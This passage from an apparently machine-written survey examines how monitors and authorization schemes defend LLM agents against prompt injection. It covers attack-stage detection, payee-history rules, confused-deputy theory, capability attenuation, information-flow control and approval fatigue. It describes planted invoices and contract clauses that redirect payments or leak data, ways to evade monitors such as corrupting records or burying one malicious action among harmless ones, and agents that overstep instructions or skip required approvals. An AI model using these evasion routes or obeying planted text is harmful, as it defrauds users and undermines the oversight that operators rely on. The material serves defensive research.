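The monitors above need a person to write down suspicious sequences. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026), in *ChainWatch*, propose to infer how far an attack has progressed, even when the individual tools are unfamiliar. ChainWatch would be an MCP proxy that turns each call and its result into 20 numbers:

- five for the kind of tool (read, write, execute, network or configure);
- one for the sensitivity of the parameters, with credentials scoring higher than file paths;
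- four for the flow of data, such as whether the call uses data from an earlier result;
- three for timing;
- seven for warning signs in the output, such as commands in the text or a changed tool definition.

A hidden Markov model then assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack.

| Stage | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Listing tools and trying several quickly |
| 2. Trust building | Harmless calls with little sensitive data |
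| 3. Injection | Instructions in a tool's output |
| 4. Escalation | A change from reading to writing, more sensitive data |
| 5. Lateral movement | Calls across servers, edits to another agent's configuration |
| 6. Exfiltration | Sending out data that the agent has read |

A hidden Markov model describes a process whose stages nobody can observe directly, but which leaves observable signs. It needs three sets of probabilities. π(s) is the probability of starting in stage s, A(s, s′) is the probability that stage s′ follows stage s, and B(s, v) says how likely stage s is to produce a call with features v. For calls with features v₁, …, vₙ, the probability of those features together with stages s₁, …, sₙ is

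π(s₁) · B(s₁, v₁) · A(s₁, s₂) · B(s₂, v₂) · … · A(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) · B(sₙ, vₙ).

A common method chooses the stages that make this product largest. A call's label therefore depends on its own features and on its neighbours. An ambiguous write is more likely to be labelled escalation if the call before it looked like an injection.

ChainWatch would apply five rules to the labels of the last ten calls:

- **R1** gives a warning when reconnaissance leads directly to sensitive data.
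- **R2** gives a warning when sensitive data flows involve two or more servers.
- **R3** blocks a network call that carries data from a late-stage read up to five calls earlier.
- **R4** gives a warning when the stage jumps by two or more.
- **R5** blocks a change to a configuration at stage 4 or later.

Narayan and colleagues gave ChainWatch a ten-call window because documented attacks take between four and seven calls. An early warning sign drops out of that window after ten calls, whereas the automaton above stays in Exposed however many calls follow.

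Their bank-fraud scenario has four calls, by which an attacker who can give instructions to a banking agent moves money to their own account.

| Call | Stage | Rule, according to Narayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| get_balance | 1 | None |
| list_payees | 2 | None |
| add_payee | 4 | R4, a warning |
| transfer_funds | 6 | R3, which blocks the call |

The last row doesn't quite follow from the rules. R3 requires a late-stage read, but the only reads in this trace are at stages 1 and 2, and add_payee is a write. If R3 doesn't apply, R4 produces only another warning for the jump from stage 4 to stage 6, and the transfer goes through unless somebody responds in time. Another scenario, about a messaging server, ends with a critical alert although it cites only R4.

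Nobody has measured how many attacks ChainWatch would detect. Narayan and colleagues call it a design specification, and their evaluation traces five scenarios on paper, using feature values they assigned for illustration. They have not estimated the transition probabilities, but they want the model to treat jumps of more than two stages as unlikely. The two parts of the design may therefore conflict, because the model would be less likely to assign the labels that trigger R4.

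The larger problem is that a customer paying a new payee makes the same four calls: they check their balance, look through their payees, add the new one and send the money. If the timing and outputs are also ordinary, the features are the same, so ChainWatch would have to treat the customer and the thief alike. Its model also has no stage for normal work. The nearest stage, "trust building", is already a step in an attack. Narayan and colleagues acknowledge that R2 could raise false alarms in companies whose work involves several services, but don't discuss false alarms for the bank.

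*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) argues that attacks through MCP mainly change the content of calls, not their structure, so a detector that relies on structure alone will fail. The bank fraud fits this description because the informative details are the new payee's account number and where the agent got it.

### Detectors trained on labelled sessions

Narayan and colleagues explain that a proper test would need labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack, and that no benchmark supplied them. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) has since provided 12,536 artificial sessions with 71,024 steps. Each step is labelled as benign, containing the injection, serving the attacker, or belonging to a failed attack.

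In some sessions the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards. In others it complies for a step or two and then returns to its task, or continues its task and acts on the injection several steps later. The collection also includes harmless sessions that resemble attacks. In one kind, according to *DriftNet* (2026), which trains a detector on this data, the agent has to deal with a genuine security warning.

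A simple classifier using surface features found 55.4% of the attacks, but only 23.1% of the delayed ones and 8.2% of those where the agent soon returned to its task. Pinjari concludes that nearly half of the attacks require a model of the sequence. The low score shows that the data isn't trivially easy, but not that a sequence model will find the attacks the classifier missed.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested whether detectors trained on AgentDrift also work on AgentDojo. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, but one of them reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo.

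Part of the failure occurs because only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift, and a detector that counts tool names cannot use names it has never seen. But Abbasi and colleagues also used a detector that ignores names and, much like ChainWatch, uses features such as session length and the share of calls that write data. They found that superficial content, such as fixed attack phrases and the templates behind the artificial sessions, separates attacks from harmless sessions within each benchmark. A high score on one benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how a detector would perform in a company with other tools.

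AlignmentCheck did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, without being trained on either benchmark. Attacks are probably so rare in practice, though, that most of its alerts would still be false. It uses an LLM to judge whether the agent's latest call serves a goal the user didn't set, given the user's request and the agent's calls so far. It leaves out the tool results, so the planted text can't reach the LLM directly. Having the user's request may explain its success, but AlignmentCheck also differs from the trained detectors in using an LLM, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

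### Where the payee came from

A fixed rule can also use more of the history than the order of the calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two banking sessions from AgentDojo with the same three calls: read_inbox, get_transactions and send_money. In the legitimate session, the inbox contains a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to an account that also appears in the list of past transactions. In the attack, the inbox contains a planted request to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account that appears only in that email.

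Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through MonPoly, a program that checks rules about sequences of events. Their five general rules all require an earlier approval for a risky action, such as a deletion, a payment or an export. The rules flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the harmless sessions. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action in them. The researchers concede that a list of keywords would have done the same.

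A more specific rule uses the history. It raises an alarm when

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p),

which means that the agent transfers money to payee p, and p has not appeared at any earlier point as a sender or recipient in the account data.

| Rule, on AgentDojo's banking tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five general rules | 97.4% | 79.2% |
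| Every transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfers to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The last two rows are based on only 25 harmless sessions, in which false alarms fell from 11 to 6. Across 700 harmless banking sessions from many models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it flags only transfers that the broader rule also flags.

An attacker can try to corrupt the history the rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged session, formatted like an entry in the account data and containing the attacker's account. The rule then accepted the payee in 94.0% of the 403 banking sessions it had flagged. They changed the rule to accept a payee only from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made, and none of the added lines worked after that. The change affected neither the detection rate nor the false alarms on the original recordings,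 so a test without an attacker would not have distinguished the two versions. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the repaired rule.

The rule would also flag a bank customer who pays somebody for the first time. For such payments, Kekatos and colleagues propose an explicit confirmation tied to the exact payee and amount. They could not test this on AgentDojo, because each user there sends a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, users can approve actions during the conversation, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded sessions they do so before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many thefts a confirmation would prevent.

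## How can a monitor tell on whose authority an action is taken?

An access log normally records which credential a program presented and what it requested. In the invoice example, the entry would look the same whether the user had ordered the payment or a sentence in an email had prompted it, so an investigator could identify the program that paid but not who caused the payment.

To tell on whose authority an agent is acting, a monitor can pass the user's identity along with each request, reduce the agents' authority at each handover, or track where the data in a call came from. These methods record different things, so a system may need more than one.

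### Why the credential is not enough

Gallo proves that no rule about credentials alone can close the gap. He treats each use of a privilege as an event

e = (o, r, ℓ),

where o is the operation, r the resource and ℓ the lineage, the chain of steps that led to the event. A policy A that considers only the credential and the requested privilege ignores ℓ, so for any two lineages

A(o, r, ℓ) = A(o, r, ℓ′).

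Such a policy must either allow both the payment the user ordered and the one the email prompted, or refuse both. Stronger credentials don't change this, because a token bound to a cryptographic key proves that the finance agent is presenting it, which is also true in a confused deputy attack.

A system therefore can't rule out confused deputies if it ignores lineage and lets deputies hold authority of their own. Few companies could manage without giving deputies some authority of their own, so Gallo gives up the policies that ignore lineage. Some familiar measures already take lineage into account to a small extent. A one-time number, for example, ties a decision to one particular request.

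### Passing the user's identity along

Miller (2026), in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, asked Google's chatbot about the problem and posted its answers to a mailing list on capabilities. Alan Karp, a list member who works on AI agent safety, found several mistakes in them. For example, the chatbot blamed a common fault in cloud services on permissive access policies, but Karp blamed it on impersonation, the only way to delegate in those systems. When a deputy impersonates its user, the receiving service can't tell them apart.

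OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, offers an alternative. An agent presents the token it received and gets a new one for the next service. The new token can name both the user and the agent now acting for them, and it can list earlier agents too. For the invoice payment, it might contain this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The user |
| Current actor | The finance agent |
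| Earlier actor | The orchestrator |
| Scope | Payments |

This is a much better record than the finance agent's credential alone. But under the standard, services must not consider earlier actors when deciding on access. The record also cannot include the sender of the email, who never held a token, so the log would show the user as the person behind a payment they had not ordered.

The exchange doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's authority either. Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and token formats with eight security requirements, based on their own reading of the specifications. By their assessment, Token Exchange records the delegation chain and issues short-lived tokens, but only partly narrows authority. They also found that it doesn't bind a token to its holder, notify other systems when a token is revoked, or move the decision outside the model. None of the nine met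 all eight requirements.

MCP's authorisation rules have a similar gap. Each token is valid for only one server, so an agent can't use a token for the mailbox server to make a payment. However, Dantuluri and Sundi found no requirement to narrow authority at each handover and no record of delegation from one agent to another.

Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, replace a broad scope such as "payments" with a structured description of what the user is approving. For a payment, this can include the amount, the currency and the payee's account. A proxy can compare the agent's call with these values and refuse the call if they differ. If the user approved only reading invoices, the proxy would refuse the planted payment.

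The extension leaves each service to define the fields and doesn't determine where the values come from. An agent that reads a false invoice may put the attacker's account number into the request for approval. The user then has to notice that the number is wrong, which is hard if they have never seen the right one.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

Some tokens make narrowing automatic. Anyone who holds a macaroon, a kind of token from 2014, can add restrictions to it before passing it on, but nobody can remove them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* extends this idea from tokens to whole chains of agents. Ordinary policy engines check a request against one principal, typically the most recent caller. The architecture instead checks it against a "composite principal", which consists of everybody in the delegation chain. If Cᵢ(t) is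 the set of unexpired rights that party i holds at time t, the chain's effective rights are the intersection

E(t) = C₁(t) ∩ C₂(t) ∩ … ∩ Cₙ(t).

An agent can therefore use a right only if every party in the chain has it. The invoice example might look like this:

| Party | Rights |
|---|---|
| User's grant for this task | Read invoices |
| Orchestrator | Read invoices, read other mail |
| Finance agent | Read invoices, pay suppliers |
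| Intersection | Read invoices |

The proxy would block the payment, even though the finance agent has a valid credential for it. The proxy would calculate the read-only limit from the recorded rights, so the limit would apply even though the orchestrator didn't mention it.

This works only if the first row contains the rights the user granted for the task. If it contained all the user's rights, and the orchestrator could also make payments, the intersection would include payments and the attack would succeed.

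The rule can also make a company grant more rights than it otherwise would. Suppose the user does want the invoices paid. The orchestrator in the table can't make payments, so the intersection would still exclude payments. The company would have to give the orchestrator a payment right that it needs only to pass on, and an attacker who compromised the orchestrator could then use that right directly.

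A deputy that checks what a requester may do must know the requester's permissions. Karp writes that in many situations this knowledge can violate policy or even the law, and he mentions HIPAA, the US law on health information. A separate monitor could calculate which permissions the user and the agent share without showing the agent the user's permissions, but the monitor itself would still need to know them.

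So far, the evidence covers only the architecture's internal workings. In tests of the policy engine, attenuation was correct in every trial, and decisions took less than ten microseconds. The paper argues for the architecture's four correctness properties without formally proving them, and it leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

### DelegateGuard

A right to "send messages" may still be too broad if it allows an agent to send any data to anyone. *DelegateGuard* therefore gives each agent a capability tied to a purpose, certain kinds of data and certain destinations. Behind each capability is a grant

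G = (h, p, L, O, S, d, r),

where

- h is the agent that holds it;
- p is the purpose;
- L is the set of labels on the data it may move, such as "confidential contract";
- O is the set of permitted operations;
- S is the set of permitted destinations, or sinks;
- d is the number of further handovers allowed;
- r records whether somebody has revoked it.

When an agent delegates a capability, the new purpose must lie within the old one, the new sets L, O and S must be subsets of the old ones, and d must be smaller. Before each action, the monitor checks that the right agent is acting, that the purpose, data, operation and destination fit the grant, and that nobody has revoked this capability or any capability it came from. The last check matters because a sub-agent may start work after the user has cancelled the task.

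For example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise a confidential contract, and the orchestrator asks a sub-agent to format the summary. A clause planted in the contract instructs the sub-agent to send all the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The sub-agent may send output only to the user, so the monitor blocks that transmission but lets the summary through.

The paper compares five treatments in office tasks involving email, calendars, contracts, code review and customer records. It tests each treatment in 45 runs with an attack and 45 without. Scripted agents issued the calls.

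| Treatment | What it checks | Attacked runs that leaked data | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Nothing | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed allowlist | Whether the workflow permits the destination | 20% | 100% |
| Label-flow control | Whether data with this label may go there | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | Whether the message contains the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | The grant and the chain behind it | 20% | 100% |

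On this test, DelegateGuard was no better than a simple list of permitted destinations. The leaks it missed all occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate destination was a comment that outsiders could read. No monitor that ignores content could have stopped those leaks. The output monitor stopped every leak, but it also blocked most of the legitimate messages that contained confidential text.

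DelegateGuard refused ten other actions that the allowlist let through. In five, a sub-agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. These results follow directly from the rules, since an allowlist cannot represent a cancelled task. They illustrate what DelegateGuard adds, but not how often a company would need it.

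A test with a real model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced similar results. The agents wrote to each other freely and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 with DelegateGuard, again only in code review. All 45 harmless tasks succeeded. In one case the model retried a forbidden transmission after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again.

The protection depends heavily on the first grant, which a trusted program called the adapter creates from the user's task, using templates in the prototype. With a narrow grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. After the researchers added one outside address for convenience, 30 succeeded, with no change to the monitor's code. Leaving a necessary operation out of the grant blocked all 45 harmless actions. An operator would soon notice that mistake, but the extra address might go unnoticed until somebody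 used it.

The labels are a weak point too. In the design, the software that fetches the data attaches the labels, and an agent can't remove them. But in a separate test against an attacker who stayed within the granted authority, the monitor accepted whatever labels the agent declared, so a compromised agent could move secret text and declare it unlabeled. Preventing this requires the system to track the data itself.

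### Tracking where the data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything a program computes from it. Suppose a program computes a value w from the inputs v₁, …, vₖ. A common pair of rules is

trusted(w) = trusted(v₁) ∧ … ∧ trusted(vₖ),

readers(w) = readers(v₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(vₖ).

One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result.

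These rules are restrictive when applied to an ordinary agent. The model computes each call from its whole context, so a single email from a stranger makes every later call untrusted. A monitor that refused untrusted payments would then refuse all payments for the rest of the session. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

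In CaMeL, one model writes a short program based only on the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values such as amounts from untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking where each value came from. If the user asked for a summary of the invoices, the program contains no payment step, and nothing in an email can add one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended system.

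That is a modest tradeoff for a guarantee about which steps the agent takes, but the guarantee doesn't cover the values used in those steps. If the user asked CaMeL to pay the invoices, the program would contain a payment step, and a false invoice could supply the account number. The interpreter would track that the number came from an email, but someone would still have to write a rule on whether payments may go to such a number.

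Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual cycle in which the planning model (the planner) chooses each step after receiving the previous result. It labels results for both trust and confidentiality. It can store an untrusted result in a variable, so that the planner receives the variable's name but not its contents. If the planner needs information about the contents, a separate model can give it a restricted answer, such as yes or no. This lets the agent adapt its plan more than a program written in advance would. FIDES helps little when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, because the planner then has to read them.

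Systems from 2026 have relaxed these rules or added to them. Kairos refers doubtful cases to a judge instead of refusing them all. DelegateGuard combines labels with a record of delegation, because labels alone don't show who holds a right, whether they may pass it on, or whether the user has withdrawn it. A monitor that used only labels could let a cancelled sub-agent continue as long as the data went to a permitted place.

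### Hardy's compiler and the intersection rule

A deputy also has work of its own, and Hardy's compiler is a good test of whether a rule allows for it. The compiler needed to write statistics to a file that its users could not access. Applying the intersection rule to the user and the compiler gives these results:

| Write | User has the right | Compiler has the right | Intersection rule | Correct decision |
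|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging output to the user's file | Yes | Yes, lent by the user | Allow | Allow |
| Debugging output to the billing file | No | Yes | Deny | Deny |
| Statistics to the statistics file | No | Yes | Deny | Allow |

The rule protects the billing records but stops the compiler from recording statistics. Giving users the right to write to the statistics file would make the third row work, but a user could then name that file as the destination for debugging output and destroy the statistics. Exempting the compiler from the rule would expose the billing file again.

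The solution depends on who designated each file. The compiler should use its own authority for the statistics file and the user's authority for the debugging output file. In the thread that Miller started, Karp writes, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He adds that the code that updates the log acts for the compiler, not the requester. Hardy's capabilities make that difference explicit. Taken literally, Karp's definition would also cover the payment gateway, which Gallo's refined definition excludes.

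AI agents have their own housekeeping tasks, such as writing audit logs. A developer can have ordinary code do this work with a separate credential, so that the model never chooses which file to write to. This is harder for an agent's long-term memory, because the model usually decides what to store and may copy a stranger's text into memory that the agent will trust in later tasks.

### The theorem that rules out confused deputies

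Gallo turns these ideas into a theorem. He describes an execution as a chain

(s₀, C₀) → (s₁, C₁) → … → (sₙ, Cₙ),

where sᵢ is a step and Cᵢ the set of privileges it carries. C₀ contains the privileges selected for the request. A transition is valid only if the new step really continues the previous one and

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ.

The theorem is that the conditions for a confused deputy can't all hold in a valid execution. The proof is that authority never grows along the chain, so Cₙ ⊆ C₀, and a privilege missing from C₀ is missing from every later step. A deputy may hold that privilege for other reasons, but it can't validly use it for this request.

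Gallo gives the statistics file its own chain. The compiler starts this chain, so C₀ contains the compiler's rights and the write is valid. This solves the problem that the intersection rule could not, but it creates a way around the theorem. A confused compiler could also start a new chain for the billing file and treat the write as housekeeping. Every step in that chain would be valid, but the write would still destroy the billing records. Gallo acknowledged this gap in July 2026 and left it to future work.

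### What the theorem depends on

Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, returned to the gap in September. He distinguishes the request that actually caused an effect from the chain to which the security system attributes it. His new theorem says that if a request req caused an effect that used the privilege (o, r), then

(o, r) ∈ C₀(req).

This rules out the housekeeping trick, but it needs two assumptions:

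- **Complete mediation.** A verifier checks every effect against the chain to which the system attributes it, and no path to the resource avoids the verifier. The verifier must check the resource that the action really affects, after resolving any aliases or redirections.
- **Causal attribution.** The system attributes every effect that a request caused to that request's chain.

Suppose a request caused an effect that requires a privilege. Causal attribution means the effect is a step in the request's chain. Complete mediation means the verifier accepted that step, so the step carried the privilege. Authority can't grow along a chain, so C₀(req) must contain the privilege too.

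In Hardy's case, the operating system could achieve complete mediation but still fail at causal attribution. It might check every write, but if it attributed the billing write to the compiler's housekeeping, it would check that write against the wrong rights. Gallo acknowledges that his construction can miss this case, because the user's choice of file reaches the compiler as data and not as a handover that the verifier observes.

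He describes other ways the record can miss a cause. A request may change a database, a queue or an agent's memory and then end. Hours later, a background program reads the changed data and starts a new chain. The original request caused the new chain, but no direct handover connects them. Limiting who may start a new chain isn't enough, because the authorised gate may start one as a result of the request.

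PIC-X, an open-source implementation of parts of Gallo's model, does not yet meet the theorem's two assumptions. Gallo says version 0.2.3 checks that authority doesn't grow but doesn't observe handovers. Any approved program that obtains a chain's token and satisfies the chain's conditions can therefore continue the chain, even if nobody gave it the token. The token's limits still restrict what such a program can do. Gallo plans to add signed records of observed handovers. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that an existing product rules out confused deputies.

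### Whether a monitor can attribute a model's actions

Complete mediation is mainly an engineering problem, but causal attribution is harder with a language model because its context mixes the user's request with text from strangers.

A proxy could attribute every call in a session to the user who started it. This requires no insight into the model and is often enough. If the user's grant covers only reading and summarising invoices, a planted request for a payment exceeds C₀, and the proxy refuses it whatever the model was responding to. This attribution works only if the session inherits nothing from earlier ones. If the agent stored a false note about somebody's administrator rights last week, the person who planted it helped cause today's action, but the session's records wouldn't show this.

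Attribution by session also fails to catch a false invoice when the user has asked the agent to pay invoices. Unless C₀ lists the exact accounts and amounts, it includes the right to pay the attacker. The theorem holds even though the attacker gets the money, because the agent used no authority beyond what the user selected.

To catch this, a monitor might treat the email as a second request, whose sender has no right to make payments. The payment would then have two causes, since neither the user's request nor the email would have produced it alone. Gallo's model assigns each effect to only one chain, so his attribution assumption can't hold for both causes. He mentions that a system could allow an action only if every request involved carries the right to it, but he doesn't adopt this rule, which would also block payment of genuine invoices.

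Running the agent again without the email can show that the email influenced the payment, but not whether its sender was entitled to influence it. The payment would probably also disappear if the email contained a genuine invoice.

A monitor has a better chance if it attributes each value in a call separately. A company could use these rules for payments:

| Part of the call | Who may determine it |
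|---|---|
| The decision to pay invoices | The user |
| The supplier's account | The company's own records |
| The amount | The invoice, up to a limit set by the company |

An invoice could then influence the amount without redirecting the money. This resembles Hardy's solution, since each choice comes with the authority of whoever made it. But the monitor must be able to trace each value to its source, which is why CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. If the planning model reads the email and writes out the account number itself, the monitor can compare the number with the company's records, but the call alone doesn't show which text the model copied it from.

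## How many false alarms do monitors raise, and what becomes of them?

The rule against paying unknown payees also stops the first payment to a genuine new supplier, which is a false alarm. Honest chains greatly outnumber attacks, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it rarely flags an honest chain.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 action chains a day, and 10 of them are attacks. The monitor flags 95% of attacks and 1% of honest chains. (These numbers are illustrative, since companies seldom know how many attacks they face.) With a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged chain is an attack:

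P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) · d / (P(attack) · d + P(honest) · f).

Each day, the monitor raises 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones. Of these roughly 1,009 alarms, 0.94% are real.

Better detection barely helps. A monitor that caught all ten attacks would raise the share to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 9.5, so

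f = 9.5 / 99,990 ≈ 0.01%.

The argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), which applies it to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. The paper's example is a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, two thirds of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one record in 100,000. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

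### What tests of agent monitors have found

Published false-alarm rates for agent monitors are mostly far above 0.01%, and many were measured on only a few dozen honest tasks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a gate that checks an agent's commands and file operations before they run. The gate appeared to refuse 11 of 54 normal operations, but a case-by-case review reduced this to 6. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

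The largest test is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode an LLM classifier replaces most requests for the user's permission. On 10,000 calls from Anthropic employees, a fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and a slower second stage reconsidered those and reduced the rate to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

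Auto mode did much worse in a test by researchers from HKUST and ETH Zurich, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary. The researchers used tasks such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job, and varied how precisely the user described them. The classifier blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions.

| Monitor | Cost to honest work | Honest work tested |
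|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | 0% of calls refused | 10 calls |
| Payee rule of Kekatos and colleagues | 24.0% of sessions flagged | 25 sessions |
| Jing's gate | 11.1% of operations refused | 54 operations |
| AIRGuard (Qin and colleagues) | Clear overreaction in 2–4% of AgentTrap tasks and 6–18% of DTAP-150 tasks | 50 tasks on each |
| Agentic Principal Chain (Muruaga) | Task completion 8.6 or 13.9 points lower | 949 pairs of a user task and a planted attack |
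| Auto mode, employees' traffic (Anthropic) | 0.4% of calls blocked | 10,000 calls |
| Auto mode, vaguer tasks (BestHub) | 19.8% of actions blocked | 111 actions |

The rows use different units, which matters most for the 0.4% false alarm rate because it is per call. If false alarms were independent, a session of 50 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one. Even 0.4% per call is high enough that most alarms would be false if dangerous calls were rare. For example, if one call in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier caught 83% of those, about 2% of its alarms would be justified.

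None of these tests could have confirmed a false alarm rate as low as 0.01%. That would take about 30,000 honest chains with no false alarms.

Counting refusals can also understate how much a defence disrupts legitimate work. Qin and colleagues used an LLM judge to mark clear overreactions, such as refusing a legitimate task. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the judge found none for the rival defence ARGUS, yet the agent completed 60% of honest tasks instead of 86%. The other tasks failed without an obvious refusal, so an operator who looked only at the alarm log would miss most of the damage.

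Monitors add little delay when fixed rules make the decision. Muruaga's authorisation check took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, on an idle machine and without network time. *NEXUS* (2026) compares a fast monitor with GPT-4o as a judge on 200 test cases. The monitor took 0.2 milliseconds and GPT-4o about 1,200, but GPT-4o was more accurate, with an F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.96 against 0.88. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines fixed checks with an LLM judge. Using the judge on every action would add 2.4 seconds to an average chain, but the fixed checks settled all but 3.1% of the decisions, which reduced the average delay to 0.073 seconds.

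### Block, warn or ask

If the monitor in the illustrative company blocks automatically, each day it stops nine or ten attacks and interrupts a thousand legitimate chains. The harm from these interruptions depends on whether the agent can recover. In auto mode, the classifier returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. Anthropic says a false alarm then usually leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent must stop and ask the user. If no user is present, the program ends.

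That limit is important because each retry also gives a hijacked agent another attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. The monitor may not check that path.

A false warning is less disruptive because the work continues, but when the warning is right, the attack continues too. Auto mode uses warnings for text that the agent has just read, when there is still time to check the action that follows. However, a model may not follow a warning. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they still permitted 349 of 447 dangerous operations. One model treated "please execute this" as the approval. A specific, well-timed warning might work better than a general instruction, but it would be a poor last line of defence.

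The monitor can also hold the call until a person reviews it. At one minute each, the company's 1,009 daily alarms would take about 17 hours to review.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many such requests stop reading them. Axelsson cites a remark from 1948 that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies from 2010 and 2013 in which people grew used to consent dialogs and accepted them without much thought. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that showing users a request doesn't ensure that they understand it.

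The best direct evidence about coding agents is an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

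The comparison makes auto mode look somewhat better than it should. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But the testers did poorly regardless of how auto mode performed, and their result fits the data from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. The 97% alone would be weak evidence, since most of those commands are probably harmless.

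Fatigue can also lead people to turn the check off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

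Past approvals may be an unreliable guide to which actions a company's users are happy to allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that some practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts or skipped the review under time pressure. If the company trained a system on those approvals, the system would learn to allow actions that users hadn't properly reviewed.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue does to safety. After ℓ reviews, the modelled reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

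r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews the person can handle before tiring. Turan applied this to 125 actions that he had labelled himself, many of them deliberately difficult. With C = 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending every action let 57% through.

An attacker can exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of the harmless actions, 50 of them are enough to give the malicious action a 40% chance of approval.

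This result follows from the assumed formula, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The experiment with paid testers supports the idea that attention falls as requests accumulate. However, Turan's reviewer catches everything at first, while the testers caught about one dangerous command in six even early on. Asking less often would therefore help, but it wouldn't make the remaining approvals reliable.

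### What an approval has to prove

A careful reviewer offers no protection if the agent can reuse or fake the reviewer's approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that a compromised agent be unable to produce the approval and that the approval be tied to the exact action that runs.

In this design, a gateway outside the agent's reach converts the call into a standard description and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The gateway displays the details to the user, whose phone signs a challenge containing the fingerprint. The gateway then runs only the call it stored. If the agent changes the account number afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. Similarly, under European payment rules, the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee displayed.

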